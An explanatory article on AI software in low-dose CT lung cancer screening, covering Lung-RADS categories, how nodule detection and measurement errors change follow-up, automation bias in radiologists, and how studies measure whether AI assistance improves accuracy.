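# AI assistance in lung cancer screening under structured reporting: accuracy, automation bias and radiologist oversight

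## Lung cancer screening, structured reports and the software that assists them

Lung cancer screening means scanning people who have no symptoms but whose age and smoking history put them at high risk, to find tumours while they are still curable. The test is low-dose CT (LDCT), a chest CT scan at reduced radiation dose. A radiologist searches the images for nodules, which are small rounded opacities in the lung, and reports them under a fixed scheme, in which a nodule's type, size and growth determine its category, and the category determines the follow-up. The best-known scheme is Lung-RADS, from the American College of Radiology. Software now finds and measures nodules, estimates how likely they are to be cancer and proposes a category, which the radiologist accepts or changes. The value of this assistance depends equally on how often the software is right and on how the radiologist responds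 when it is wrong.

### The scan and the people who have it

Programmes choose participants mainly by age and pack-years (one pack-year is a packet of cigarettes a day for a year). The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends an annual scan for adults aged 50 to 80 with at least 20 pack-years who still smoke or who stopped within the past 15 years. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* (Sakoda and Henderson, 2025) describes the different criteria used in other countries. The United Kingdom invites current and former smokers aged 55 to 74, then uses a statistical model to calculate each person's risk. Taiwan also accepts people who have never smoked but have a family history of lung cancer. Japan has offered chest X-rays from the age of 40 since 1987, and LDCT is available there only opportunistically.

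In the US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), three annual rounds of low-dose CT led to 20% fewer lung cancer deaths than chest X-rays did. In the Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial, four rounds reduced lung cancer deaths by 24% over ten years. Sakoda and Henderson report a pooled reduction of 16% across nine trials, though the review *Lung cancer screening* notes that deaths from all causes fell only slightly. The American Lung Association's latest figure for uptake is about 24.4% of eligible Americans, up from 18.2% in 2022 (Stempniak, *Nearly 25% of eligible Americans now screened for lung cancer*).

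An LDCT scan is a stack of thin cross-sections through the chest. The NLST used less than a quarter of the standard CT dose, according to *Lung cancer in the emergency department*. The lower dose makes the image noisier, which can hide faint findings. *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT* (Snoeckx, Silva and colleagues, 2025), the nodule recommendation of the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, includes the case of a 60-year-old woman with a 7 mm solid nodule in the wall of a lung cyst. The nodule was an invasive cancer, and the hazy tissue around it was visible only on the standard-dose scan before her operation.

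### Nodules, and why most of them are harmless

Radiologists sort nodules by density. A solid nodule completely hides the lung tissue it occupies. A ground-glass, or non-solid, nodule is a hazy patch through which vessels and airways remain visible. A part-solid nodule has a solid portion inside a ground-glass one. "Subsolid" covers both ground-glass and part-solid nodules.

The type of nodule affects what the radiologist looks for. In a solid nodule, the main warning sign is growth. In a subsolid nodule, it is the solid portion, whose size is the best guide on CT to whether a tumour has begun to invade the surrounding tissue. Subsolid cancers usually advance slowly, so doctors can often monitor them over several scans instead of operating at once.

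Most nodules are not cancer. Many small solid ones are lymph nodes within the lung, typically beside a fissure (the boundary between two lobes) or near the chest wall. Snoeckx and colleagues report that up to 28% of nodules seen at screening lie beside a fissure. Other nodules are granulomas (small areas of healed inflammation) or hamartomas (benign growths that often contain fat or a popcorn-like pattern of calcium). A plug of mucus in an airway can also look like a nodule, but it is usually gone by the next scan. In the NLST, 24.2% of screens were positive, and 96.4% of those were benign, according to *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*.

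Early cancers can be hard to tell from benign nodules because both appear as small rounded opacities. On a single scan, calcium or fat can show that a nodule is benign, and a spiky margin can make cancer more likely. For the rest, radiologists usually repeat the scan and look for growth. This test is imperfect because lymph nodes in the lung can grow about as fast as cancers, and a cancer may show no measurable growth between scans. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026), which explains the rules of Australia's national programme, cites a series of 76 screen-detected cancers in which only 7% had grown measurably after three months.

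### Structured reports and Lung-RADS

Structured reporting replaces free text with fixed fields and categories. For each relevant nodule, the radiologist records its position, type, size and change since the last scan, and the report ends with a category and the action attached to it. A free-text report might read "a small nodule, probably benign, follow-up advised", leaving the referring doctor to decide when and how to follow up. With structured reports, two radiologists who see the same findings should recommend the same action, and a screening programme can count its results.

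The NLST protocol counted any non-calcified nodule of 4 mm or more as a positive result and provided follow-up guidelines without making them compulsory (*Differences in Patient Outcomes of Prevalence, Interval, and Screen-Detected Lung Cancers*). The trial led to fewer deaths, but a great many people had unnecessary further scans or biopsies. In response, the American College of Radiology created Lung-RADS in 2014. *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023) states that the first version raised the threshold for a positive nodule on a first scan from 4 mm, measured at its widest, to an average diameter of 6 mm. *Pulmonary nodules* reports that when researchers applied the new rules to the old NLST scans, the false-positive rate at the first screen fell from 26.6% to 12.8%. The new rules also missed a small number of cancers that the old threshold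 would have caught.

The American College of Radiology revised Lung-RADS in 2019 and 2022, and UA.News' *US College of Radiology updates lung CT evaluation rules* reports the release of v2026. The scheme's purpose has stayed the same. The College's *Lung CT Screening Reporting & Data System (Lung-RADS®)* calls it a "quality assurance tool" for standardising reports and recommendations and monitoring outcomes. It is not a formula for calculating an individual's chance of having cancer.

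The categories run from 1 to 4 in order of rising suspicion. Category 1 is a negative scan and category 2 a scan with benign findings, and in both cases the person returns in a year. Category 3 means "probably benign" and leads to another LDCT in six months. Category 4 is suspicious. A person in 4A, its lower level, returns in three months, while 4B and 4X lead to further tests or a referral. Category 0 is for a scan that the radiologist cannot yet classify, for example because the lung looks infected. If a person has several nodules, the scan gets the category of the most suspicious one.

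A scan in category 3 or 4 is called a positive screen, and a nodule that puts it in either category is called an actionable nodule. American papers use "positive" this way, but European authors commonly divide results into negative, indeterminate and positive, and classify a category 3 scan as indeterminate. Positive rates from American and European studies are therefore not directly comparable.

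European schemes, including the NELSON protocol, the British Thoracic Society guideline and the 2025 recommendation by Snoeckx and colleagues, assess solid nodules mainly by volume and volume growth. Japanese radiologists have their own categories for screening CT, including the Sendai score.

### What the software does

Products differ in how many steps they cover. The first step is to mark candidates, meaning every place in the scan that resembles a nodule. Some marks fall on vessels or scars, and the radiologist has to dismiss them.

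Next the software segments each nodule by drawing a three-dimensional boundary around it, and computes the diameter and volume from the region inside. Every later step depends on that boundary. In *Lung cancer screening by nodule volume in Lung-RADS v1.1*, two experienced chest radiologists jointly reviewed all the software's marks on 1,248 people's scans, checked each segmentation and adjusted its settings where the outline was wrong. Different products, or different releases of one product, can outline the same nodule differently, so the Italian college of thoracic radiology, in *Low-dose CT for lung cancer screening*, recommends that a programme keep to the same software and release over time.

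If the person has had an earlier scan, the software matches each nodule to the same nodule on that scan and calculates the change. Computer measurement has a clear advantage over manual measurement here. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its diameter, so a nodule that doubles in volume gets only 26% wider. A 6 mm nodule would grow to about 7.6 mm, an increase of 1.6 mm. Two radiologists who measure the same nodule by hand can differ by as much as 1.7 mm in either direction, according to figures in Snoeckx and colleagues, so they can miss a doubling or record one where nothing has grown. Growth is often expressed as the volume doubling time, the number of days the nodule would take to double in volume at its present rate. A nodule that grows from 100 to 150 cubic millimetres in 90 days has a doubling time of about 154 days.

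The fourth step is a cancer risk score, which software can produce in two ways. One is a statistical model with a short list of inputs. The best known, the PanCan or Brock model, calculates the probability of cancer from age, sex, family history, emphysema, the number of nodules and the nodule's size, type, position and margin. It does not account for growth, so Australia's programme uses it only for a first scan. The model separates people at low and high risk well. McCusker and colleagues cite early data from the International Lung Screening Trial, in which 3,381 of 4,494 participants scored below 1.5% and only eight of them were diagnosed with lung cancer within two years. Of the 125 participants who scored 30% or more or had a finding that worried the radiologist, 58 were diagnosed in the same period.

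The other way is deep learning, in which a neural network trained on many scans with known outcomes estimates the probability of cancer from the image of the nodule, sometimes with a few clinical facts. A radiologist can see which inputs raised a PanCan score, but a deep-learning score comes without that breakdown. When Snoeckx and colleagues published their recommendation in July 2025, no management guideline had built such a model into its rules, although several products existed and prospective tests were under way.

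Last, the software applies the reporting scheme's rules to the nodule type, size and growth it has recorded, and proposes a category. This step is mostly arithmetic, so a wrong category usually results from an earlier error in the nodule's outline or type.

Buyers should distinguish detection software from risk-scoring software, even where one product contains both. Detection software (often called CADe, or computer-aided detection) locates nodules. It can work perfectly and still mark dozens of harmless lymph nodes, because a lymph node is a nodule. Risk-scoring software (CADx, or computer-aided diagnosis) estimates whether a nodule is cancer, and a product that scores one nodule at a time cannot score a nodule that nobody has marked. A claim of "95% sensitivity" is therefore hard to interpret until the vendor says whether it refers to nodules or to cancers.

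### How studies measure accuracy, and the names for error

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a test calls positive, and specificity is the share of cancer-free scans that it calls negative. Mao and colleagues pooled 27 studies of the first version of Lung-RADS and found a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.90. If 1,000 people are scanned and 19 have lung cancer, which is the median proportion in those studies, about 18 of the 19 will screen positive, and so will about 98 of the 981 without cancer. Roughly one in six people who screen positive will therefore have cancer, even though sensitivity and specificity are both high. Specificity also varied with the population. It was 0.87 in studies of high-risk groups and 0.95 in studies of general populations.

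Whether a positive screen counts as false also depends on the length of follow-up. *Transporting Lung Cancer Screening Effects From National Lung Screening Trial* counts it as false if no lung cancer is diagnosed within a year. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, an experiment with American and Japanese radiologists, allows two years. If doctors diagnose a tumour 18 months after a positive scan, the scan is therefore a false positive under the first rule but a true positive under the second.

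That experiment is a reader study, in which several readers interpret the same set of scans, usually with and without AI. Six radiologists in each country took part, making 7,524 interpretations of the 627 scans. Cancer was present in 141 scans (22%), more than ten times the proportion in ordinary screening. Reader studies need this enrichment because readers would otherwise have to interpret thousands of scans to see enough cancers, but it makes the task unlike a normal day's work.

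The readers also rated their suspicion from 0 to 100. These ratings were used to calculate the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Without AI, the American readers had an AUC of 0.70, so they rated the scan with cancer as more suspicious in about 70% of such pairs.

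An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a negative screen and the next one. For example, a man whose scan was category 2 in March might cough blood in October, and a new scan might show a tumour. Either the tumour grew quickly or the radiologist missed it, and the only way to find out is to review the March images. Tumours that do not look like ordinary nodules are easy to miss. McCusker and colleagues note that 22% of the missed cancers in the NELSON trial began as lesions in an airway.

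Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In a commission error, the radiologist accepts a false positive or a wrong category. For instance, the software may include a neighbouring vessel in the outline of a nodule, making the measurement too large, and the radiologist signs the proposed category 4A although the vessel is plainly visible. The patient then comes back in three months instead of a year. In an omission error, the radiologist misses a finding because the software did not mark it, for example by moving from mark to mark and passing over a tumour in the wall of an airway.

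Deskilling is the gradual loss of a skill through reliance on the software. A radiologist who has accepted automatic measurements for years may no longer be able to measure the solid portion of a part-solid nodule reliably by hand when the system is down.

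## Assigning a Lung-RADS category and finding where the software gets it wrong

Software can get a nodule's type, size or growth wrong, and the effect on the patient varies widely. Depending on the nodule, a 1 mm error can halve the time to the next scan or change nothing. Services have used the v2022 Lung-RADS thresholds since November 2022, and the American College of Radiology released the next version, v2026, on 30 November 2026.

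### From the scan to the category

The radiologist starts by finding the most suspicious nodule, which may not be the largest. Under the American College of Radiology's v2022 rules, a ground-glass nodule of 25 mm is category 2 and a new solid nodule of 4 mm is category 3, so a scan that shows both is category 3. When a person has several nodules, the radiologist may have to categorize each one and use the highest category.

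A nodule that contains fat, or calcium in a recognised benign pattern, leaves the scan in category 1. A solid nodule against the pleura (the membrane around the lung) is category 2 if it is smaller than 10 mm, smooth, and oval, lens-shaped or triangular.

For the remaining nodules, the type determines which thresholds apply. A solid or ground-glass nodule needs only a measurement of the whole nodule. A part-solid nodule also needs a measurement of its solid part, because the size of that part usually decides the category.

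The radiologist measures the nodule's long and short axes to one decimal place, in whichever plane shows its true size, and takes the mean. A nodule of 8.4 by 6.8 mm has a mean diameter of 7.6 mm. The College also gives each diameter threshold as the volume of a sphere with that diameter, so 6 mm corresponds to 113 mm³ and 8 mm to 268 mm³.

The next step is to compare the scan with earlier ones. Thresholds are stricter for a new nodule than for one seen on the first (baseline) screening scan. Growth means an increase in mean diameter of more than 1.5 mm within 12 months.

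| Category and next step | Solid nodule | Part-solid nodule | Ground-glass nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: LDCT in 12 months | Baseline: under 6 mm. New: under 4 mm | Baseline: under 6 mm in total | Under 30 mm, even if new or growing. 30 mm or more if stable or slowly growing |
| 3: LDCT in 6 months | Baseline: 6 to under 8 mm. New: 4 to under 6 mm | Baseline: 6 mm or more in total, solid part under 6 mm. New: under 6 mm in total | Baseline or new: 30 mm or more |
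| 4A: LDCT in 3 months | Baseline: 8 to under 15 mm. New: 6 to under 8 mm. Growing: under 8 mm | Baseline: 6 mm or more in total, solid part 6 to under 8 mm. New or growing solid part under 4 mm | No size threshold |
| 4B: further tests or referral | Baseline: 15 mm or more. New or growing: 8 mm or more | Baseline: solid part 8 mm or more. New or growing solid part of 4 mm or more | No size threshold |

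A nodule can change category without meeting this definition of growth. If a solid nodule measures 7.4 mm one year and 8.2 mm the next, the 0.8 mm increase does not count as growth, but the nodule becomes 4A because it has crossed the 8 mm threshold. If it had measured 6.5 mm the year before, the 1.7 mm increase would count as growth, and the nodule would be 4B. A solid or part-solid nodule that grows a little every year may also be classified as 4B, even if it never grows more than 1.5 mm in 12 months. Software that compares only the last two scans cannot detect that pattern.

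The College's definition of growth lists 2 mm³ beside the 1.5 mm threshold, which is roughly the volume of a sphere 1.5 mm across. But a nodule that grows from 6 to 7.5 mm in diameter gains about 108 mm³, so software that treated every gain above 2 mm³ as growth would report growth in a great many stable nodules.

Separate rules cover lesions that do not look like ordinary nodules. A nodule in a segmental or larger airway is 4A on a first scan and 4B if it is still there three months later. A cyst with a wall at least 2 mm thick is also 4A, whereas a thin-walled cyst with a single chamber gets no category. The radiologist can move a category 3 or 4 nodule to 4X if it has a spiky margin, if lymph nodes are enlarged, or if it is a ground-glass nodule that has doubled in size within a year.

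The only modifier in v2022 is S, which marks an important finding unrelated to lung cancer. The College expects it on about 10% of scans. It does not change the category but adds whatever action the other finding requires.

Finally, the radiologist looks up the recommended follow-up, which is timed from the date of the current scan. A nodule that is stable or smaller drops from category 4A to category 3 after three months, or from category 3 to category 2 after six months. The College estimates that 39% of scans are category 1, 45% category 2, 9% category 3, 4% category 4A, 2% category 4B and fewer than 1% category 4X, so about 15% of screens should be positive.

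### What v2026 changed, and the 7.6 mm nodule

According to UA.News, radiologists using v2026 should report nodule sizes in whole millimetres, and a new definition of growth allows for the variability of CT measurement. The College has reworded the category descriptions to convey the level of suspicion more clearly, and has clarified the rules for certain ground-glass nodules, nodules in contact with the pleura and atypical cysts. The new version specifies when PET/CT, which shows how actively tissue takes up a radioactive tracer, is appropriate. Under v2022, radiologists could consider it when a solid nodule, or the solid part of a nodule, measured 8 mm or more. v2026 also recommends a multidisciplinary discussion for some clinical situations.

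Rounding to whole millimetres is a return to an earlier practice. Version 1.0 called for rounding the mean diameter to the nearest whole number, and v1.1 replaced this in 2019 with one decimal place, as GO2 for Lung Cancer's *Latest Update to Lung-RADS 1.1 Is Complete* explains. A fair argument for rounding is that the decimal suggests a precision that manual measurement lacks.

The change could affect patients whose nodules lie just below a threshold. Suppose a first scan shows a solid nodule with a mean diameter of 7.6 mm. Under v1.0, the radiologist would round this to 8 mm and assign category 4A, with another scan in three months. Under v1.1 and v2022, the diameter stays at 7.6 mm and the nodule is category 3, with another scan in six months. Under v2026, the report will again give 8 mm.

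The new category depends on whether 8 mm is still the threshold and whether it applies to the rounded size or the original measurement. The UA.News account includes neither detail. If v2026 keeps the threshold and applies it to the rounded size, the nodule is 4A again, but if the original measurement counts, the nodule remains category 3. A service should check both points in the College's own document before changing its report templates.

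If the rounded size determines the category, rounding can only move a nodule up. Every threshold is a whole number, so a 7.6 mm nodule rounds up to 8 mm and moves into 4A, while an 8.4 mm nodule rounds down to 8 mm and stays in 4A. On a first scan, this would affect solid nodules of 5.5 to 5.9 mm, 7.5 to 7.9 mm and 14.5 to 14.9 mm.

Rounding can overstate or understate growth. A nodule that goes from 6.4 to 7.6 mm has gained 1.2 mm, but the reported diameters would be 6 and 8 mm, a difference of 2 mm. One that goes from 6.5 to 8.4 mm has gained 1.9 mm, but the reported diameters would be 7 and 8 mm, a difference of 1 mm. Software that follows v2026 therefore needs the new definition of growth as well as the new rounding rule.

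Software built for v1.1 or v2022 will still propose category 3 for the 7.6 mm nodule. *Lung-RADS v2022 Update* (2025) confirms that the size thresholds did not change between those versions. Software that classifies by volume will also propose category 3, because a 7.6 mm sphere has a volume of about 230 mm³, below the 268 mm³ threshold. A radiologist working to v2026 might then enter "8 mm" and accept the proposed category. If the rounded size counts, the signed report will contain a category 4A measurement but recommend the follow-up for category 3.

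Software that applies older Lung-RADS rules can produce other mismatches. A 25 mm ground-glass nodule on a first scan was category 3 under v1.0, which set the threshold at 20 mm, but has been category 2 since v1.1 raised the threshold to 30 mm. *ACR Lung-RADS v2022* (2024) also describes how v1.1 introduced criteria for benign-looking nodules beside a fissure, and how v2022 added guidance for nodules along the pleura in general. Software using the v1.1 rules could therefore put a smooth, triangular 7 mm nodule on the chest wall in category 3, when v2022 makes it category 2. A buyer needs to know which version the product applies and should re-test the product whenever the version changes.

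### How each software error moves the category

If the software misses the nodule that would have decided the category, the scan gets the category of the next most suspicious nodule, or category 1 if there is none. A person with a missed 4B nodule may then not return for a year. A false mark can raise the category. If the software outlines a vessel as an 8 mm solid nodule, for example, it will propose 4A. Radiologists have a better chance of correcting a false mark because they can see it on the screen, whereas they find a missed nodule only by searching the lungs themselves.

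Getting a nodule's type wrong can change the follow-up even when the measurement is correct. On a first scan, a 9 mm nodule is category 2 if it is ground-glass, category 3 if it is part-solid with a 5 mm solid part, and 4A if it is solid. The next scan is due in 12, six or three months respectively. Mislabelling a nodule as solid can lower its category, so erring towards "solid" is not always safer. A 12 mm part-solid nodule with a 9 mm solid part is 4B, which calls for further tests or a referral. If the software labels it a 12 mm solid nodule, it becomes 4A, and the patient waits three months for another scan.

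Size errors matter most near a threshold. A solid nodule that measures 11 mm on a first scan stays in category 4A even if the software is wrong by 2 mm in either direction, but one of 7.9 mm changes category if the software adds 0.1 mm. The risk is greater when the software also calculates growth. For example, a 7 mm solid nodule that has not changed since the last scan six months ago should drop from category 3 to category 2. If the new outline includes part of a vessel and the software measures 8.6 mm, the nodule appears to have grown by 1.6 mm and passed 8 mm, so the software proposes category 4B.

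The size rules do not use the lobe, so naming the wrong one does not by itself change the category. At the next scan, however, a radiologist who looks for last year's nodule in the right middle lobe, when it was in the upper lobe, may decide that the upper-lobe nodule is new and apply the stricter thresholds for new nodules. A wrong lobe can also be a sign that the software and the radiologist have chosen different nodules as the most suspicious.

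The software can also propose the wrong category if it matches a nodule incorrectly to the earlier scan. If it fails to match an unchanged 7 mm solid nodule, it will treat the nodule as new and propose 4A. It can also match a new 5 mm solid nodule to an old neighbour of similar size, so that the new nodule looks stable and gets category 2 instead of 3. To catch either mistake, the radiologist has to look at both scans and confirm that the software has compared the same nodule.

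### How often software and radiologists disagree

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) examined how often a product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration disagreed with radiologists in routine work at Massachusetts General Hospital. It compared the software's output with the signed reports for 650 consecutive chest CT examinations without contrast, in patients aged 21 or over. Eighteen thoracic radiologists had written those reports with the output available to them. A thoracic radiologist with 21 years' experience reviewed the cases where the software and the report differed.

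The software and the original report agreed fully in 104 examinations (16.0%) and differed in the other 546 (84.0%). In 340 examinations (52.3%), the researchers judged that the disagreement involved an actionable nodule. The disagreement was about detection in 180 of these, size in 70, lobe in 50 and nodule type in 40. The remaining 206 examinations differed only on nodules or features that would not affect the category. The reviewing radiologist sided with the original report in all but two examinations.

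The researchers did not count changed categories, so these figures do not mean that the software would have assigned the wrong category to half the patients. Their scoring was also broad. An examination was discordant if the software and the report differed on the number of harmless nodules. Errors in identifying a nodule's lobe counted as serious, although the lobe does not affect the category. Without the 50 examinations with these errors, the share with an actionable disagreement would be 44.6%.

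A figure legend in the study raises more doubt about the 52.3%. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues give solid nodules of at least 6 mm as an example of actionable nodules, but the legend describes nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm as missed actionable ones. A 4 mm solid nodule is category 3 only if it is new, and a 2 mm one is category 2 even if it is new. It is unclear how many of the 180 detection errors involved nodules this small. The study also does not separate the errors into missed nodules and false marks, which have opposite effects on the patient.

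The study tested one product on patients having ordinary chest CT rather than screening. The reference standard was also weak, because the reviewing radiologist saw both the software's output and the original report and knew which was which. The researchers acknowledge that the reporting radiologists' access to the output could have made agreement look better than it was, but they infer from the low agreement that many readers did not rely on the software. A service can conclude from this study that a cleared product may disagree with its radiologists very often, but not that it should expect 52.3% of the product's categories to be wrong.

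*Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program* (dos Santos, Teles and colleagues, 2025) compares categories more directly. Software analyzed 779 LDCT scans from 2013 and 2014. Two thoracic radiologists who had not seen its output read the same scans and agreed on a v1.1 category for each. The radiologists classified 147 scans (19%) as positive, and the software classified 272 (35%) as positive. The software alone classified 136 scans as positive, and the radiologists alone classified 11.

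The software and the radiologists chose the same category for 367 scans (47%). In 228 of the disagreements, the choice was between categories 1 and 2, which both mean a scan in a year. The two agreed on follow-up for 596 scans (77%). The software proposed more urgent follow-up on 169 scans and less urgent follow-up on 14.

Some of those 14 disagreements were large. The software put one scan in category 1 that the radiologists had put in 4B. This contradicts the statement in the paper's discussion section that the software missed no category 4 scans. The lesion proved harmless, with nothing abnormal on PET/CT and no change after 12 months. In another case, the software proposed 4B for what proved to be tuberculosis, which the radiologists had recorded as a significant finding other than cancer.

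Nine people in the programme had lung cancer, and the software put all nine scans in category 3 or higher, though it proposed 4A for one that the radiologists had classed as 4B. Nine cancers are too few to establish how many the software would miss, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to about 66%. The paper's headline sensitivity of 92.5% measures agreement with the radiologists' positive calls rather than the share of cancers detected. Ivan Drokin, one of the paper's authors, worked for the company Intellogic and had earlier published the design of the network.

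In the study, the software detected 784 nodules larger than 6 mm and missed 39, of which 62% were subsolid. The largest missed nodule measured 44 mm. The software also drew an unsatisfactory outline around 86 of the nodules it detected (11%). Nearly all of these were solid, and most lay close to the pleura, where nodules are hard to separate from the chest wall. A radiologist using this product would do well to search separately for subsolid nodules and to check the outline of every solid nodule near the pleura.

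### Agreement between readers, and categories from report text

Software may also make radiologists more consistent with one another. *Future implications of artificial intelligence in lung cancer screening* (Quirk, Mac Donnchadha and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2021 experiment by Park and colleagues. Readers assigned Lung-RADS categories to 200 NLST scans with and without a commercial product from the Korean company VUNO. With the software, agreement between readers improved slightly, disagreement over nodule size fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, and readers tended to move scans into higher categories.

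Better agreement does not show that the categories were right, because two radiologists who accept the same faulty outline will agree on the wrong size. The shift to higher categories could mean that the readers found more cancers or that they recalled more healthy people, and only the eventual diagnoses can show which. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) reports a randomised trial at health check-ups in which AI assistance led to more positive nodules and more follow-up scans, but doctors diagnosed no lung cancers in either group during the reported follow-up.

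A language model can instead assign a category by applying the Lung-RADS rules to the text of a report, so its result depends entirely on what the radiologist has written. If the report of a first scan mentions "an 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" without giving its type, the category could be 2, 3 or 4A (or 4B, if a part-solid nodule is almost entirely solid), and the model should prompt the radiologist for the type instead of choosing a category. The model also needs the Lung-RADS version that applies and whether the nodule was there before.

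Such a model could be useful for checking consistency, for example by flagging a report that describes a new solid nodule of 9 mm but assigns category 3, but it could not detect that the nodule actually measured 7 mm or that the radiologist had missed a second one. When a vendor quotes an accuracy figure for the model, the buyer should ask whether its answers were checked against the report or against a fresh reading of the scan.

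### What a wrong category costs the patient

A category that is too high usually leads to extra scans. Suppose the software measures a harmless 5 mm solid nodule as 8 mm on a first scan, and the radiologist accepts category 4A. The person returns after three months instead of 12. If the nodule then looks stable, it drops to category 3 and the next scan is six months later, after which the interval returns to a year. The person has three follow-up scans in 21 months when one would have been enough. In the Brazilian study, the software alone would have recalled 136 of the 632 people whose scans the radiologists considered negative. It put eight of them in 4B, which can lead to PET/CT or a biopsy.

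A category that is too low can delay a patient's next scan, even if the patient keeps every appointment. The software in the Brazilian study would have had ten people wait a year for follow-up when the radiologists wanted to see them in six months. Such errors add to delays that are already common. I.M. Matters' *Diagnostic follow-up after positive lung cancer screening often falls short* (2025) describes a study of 64,555 Americans aged 65 or over with a first positive screen, of whom 59.7% received the recommended follow-up and 32.3% received less.

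The American Watch the Spot trial compared less and more frequent scanning in 34,686 patients with a newly found nodule of 15 mm or less, discovered by screening or by chance. *Methods for the Watch the Spot Trial* explains that the researchers randomised whole hospitals or health systems, not individual patients. One group followed less intensive schedules based on current guidelines and the other followed the more intensive schedules used previously, according to Europa Press' *Un seguimiento menos intensivo de los nódulos pulmonares pequeños*. The trial tested whether the less intensive approach was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The main outcome was the number of cancers that grew beyond 20 mm.

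HealthDay (2026) reports that doctors diagnosed lung cancer within 27 months in 273 of 17,841 patients (about 1.5%) in the less intensive group and 231 of 16,845 (about 1.4%) in the more intensive group. Among the cancers with available data, 36.3% in the less intensive group were larger than 20 mm at diagnosis, compared with 27.7% in the more intensive group. If those percentages held for all the cancers, about 5.6 patients per 1,000 in the less intensive group had a cancer larger than 20 mm, compared with 3.8 per 1,000 in the more intensive group.

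After adjustment, the less intensive group still had more of these larger cancers. The difference exceeded the non-inferiority margin but was not statistically significant, so the trial did not establish either that the less intensive schedules were safe enough or that they were worse. The researchers concluded that neither strategy was clearly superior, but that the results "raise concerns about the less intensive recommendations".

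The trial compared planned schedules and did not test wrong categories. Its results are still relevant to software that puts nodules in too low a category, because the patient then gets fewer scans than even the current guidelines recommend. About 98.5% of the patients had no lung cancer diagnosis within 27 months, and a longer interval would do no harm to most people like them, but it would put the few whose nodule is an early cancer at risk.

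## Judging whether AI assistance makes radiologists more accurate

Radiologists with AI assistance report more nodules than radiologists without it, and in most studies they also call more screens positive. It is much less certain that they find more cancers. Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, where the readings don't affect any patient's care. Before-and-after comparisons in working clinics are more realistic, but the readers and patients may change at the same time as the software. A randomised trial avoids that problem, but one reported by researchers in Seoul in 2026 had 911 participants, too few to show an effect on cancer detection.

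### A small gain in a well-designed reader study

In the two-country experiment *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, each radiologist read half of the scans with the software and half without it, waited a month, and then read the same scans with the conditions swapped. Each radiologist was their own control, so differences in skill between groups of radiologists cannot explain the results.

With the software, the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.72 among the six American readers and from 0.93 to 0.96 among the six Japanese readers. The increase was 0.023 in both countries, or about two more correctly ranked pairs of scans in every 100. The American result was statistically significant (p = 0.02) on a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.04. The Japanese result was not significant (p = 0.18), and those scans included only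 17 cancers.

The software mainly helped the readers dismiss harmless nodules. Specificity for a positive screen rose by 5.5 percentage points in the American arm, from 57% to 63% after rounding, and by 6.7 points in the Japanese arm, from 23% to 30%. Sensitivity did not change significantly in either arm, going from 67.3% to 67.5% in the American arm and from 98% to 100% in the Japanese arm.

These specificities are far lower than they would be in ordinary screening, because the researchers chose difficult scans. For each person with cancer, they used the earliest scan within two years before the diagnosis, when the tumour was likely to be least obvious. The American cancer-free scans included 54 from people whose nodules had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy. Another 150 came equally from five groups, ranging from no nodules to nodules of 15 mm or more. Large benign nodules are far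 less common in ordinary screening, so there are fewer false positives for the software to correct.

The researchers estimated the effect of this selection by reweighting the NLST scans to match the trial's whole population. In the reweighted data, specificity rose from 83% to 86% with AI assistance, a gain of 3.4 points. Among 1,000 people without cancer, that would mean about 34 fewer false positives, compared with 55 in the enriched set. The researchers' cut-off for significance was either 0.0125 or 0.01, depending on the number of comparisons, so the gain's p-value of 0.011 meets the first but not the second.

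Reweighting corrects the mix of scans but not the way the radiologists behaved. They knew that the set contained extra cancers, although not how many, and they could not look up a patient's smoking history. No patient would have an extra scan or a delayed diagnosis because of their answers. The systematic review *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024) counts such test sessions as a source of bias because radiologists are known to read differently in clinical practice. The readers in the two-country experiment averaged 17 years' experience in the United States and almost 23 in Japan, so less experienced radiologists might gain more from the software or be misled by it more often. The software can also make some individual readings worse even when average accuracy improves.

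The software's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its effect on the readers. On the American scans, it had an AUC of 0.75, higher than the readers' average even when they used it. On the Japanese scans, its AUC was 0.88, below the readers' unaided 0.93, yet their specificity still improved with its help. A buyer therefore needs results for radiologists using the product as well as for the product alone. Google developed this software, employed most of the researchers and has licensed the models to two companies, so an independent test would be more convincing.

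### How the choice of scans affects the result

In January 2026, Jamie Schroeder of Georgetown University Medical Center and colleagues published an experiment that found a much larger gain. According to Yee in *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT*, 16 radiologists each read 340 scans with and without AI, a month apart, and sensitivity increased by 24.3% with AI.

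That percentage is relative. In absolute terms, sensitivity rose by about 14 percentage points, from 0.59 to 0.73, so the average reader found 73 of every 100 cancers instead of 59. Specificity was 0.92 without AI and 0.91 with it, so the researchers' claim that the software did not meaningfully raise false positives is accurate for these scans.

But the scans may have made false positives unusually easy to avoid. Of these scans, 133 (39%) contained cancer, 146 were normal and 61 showed benign nodules, which Yee describes as 4 mm or smaller. If that is right, none of the benign nodules was of the size that usually causes a false positive. A radiologist has little reason to recall a patient for a nodule that small, whether or not the software marks it. The two-country experiment was at the opposite extreme, with many large benign nodules. A screening service therefore can't use either specificity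 figure to estimate how many healthy people it would recall.

The set also included 131 non-screening scans, although Yee reports that the gains were largest in screening. She does not name the study's funder. Schroeder's team both trained and tested the algorithm, so a buyer should check the paper's funding and disclosure statements and ask for an evaluation by people with no stake in the product.

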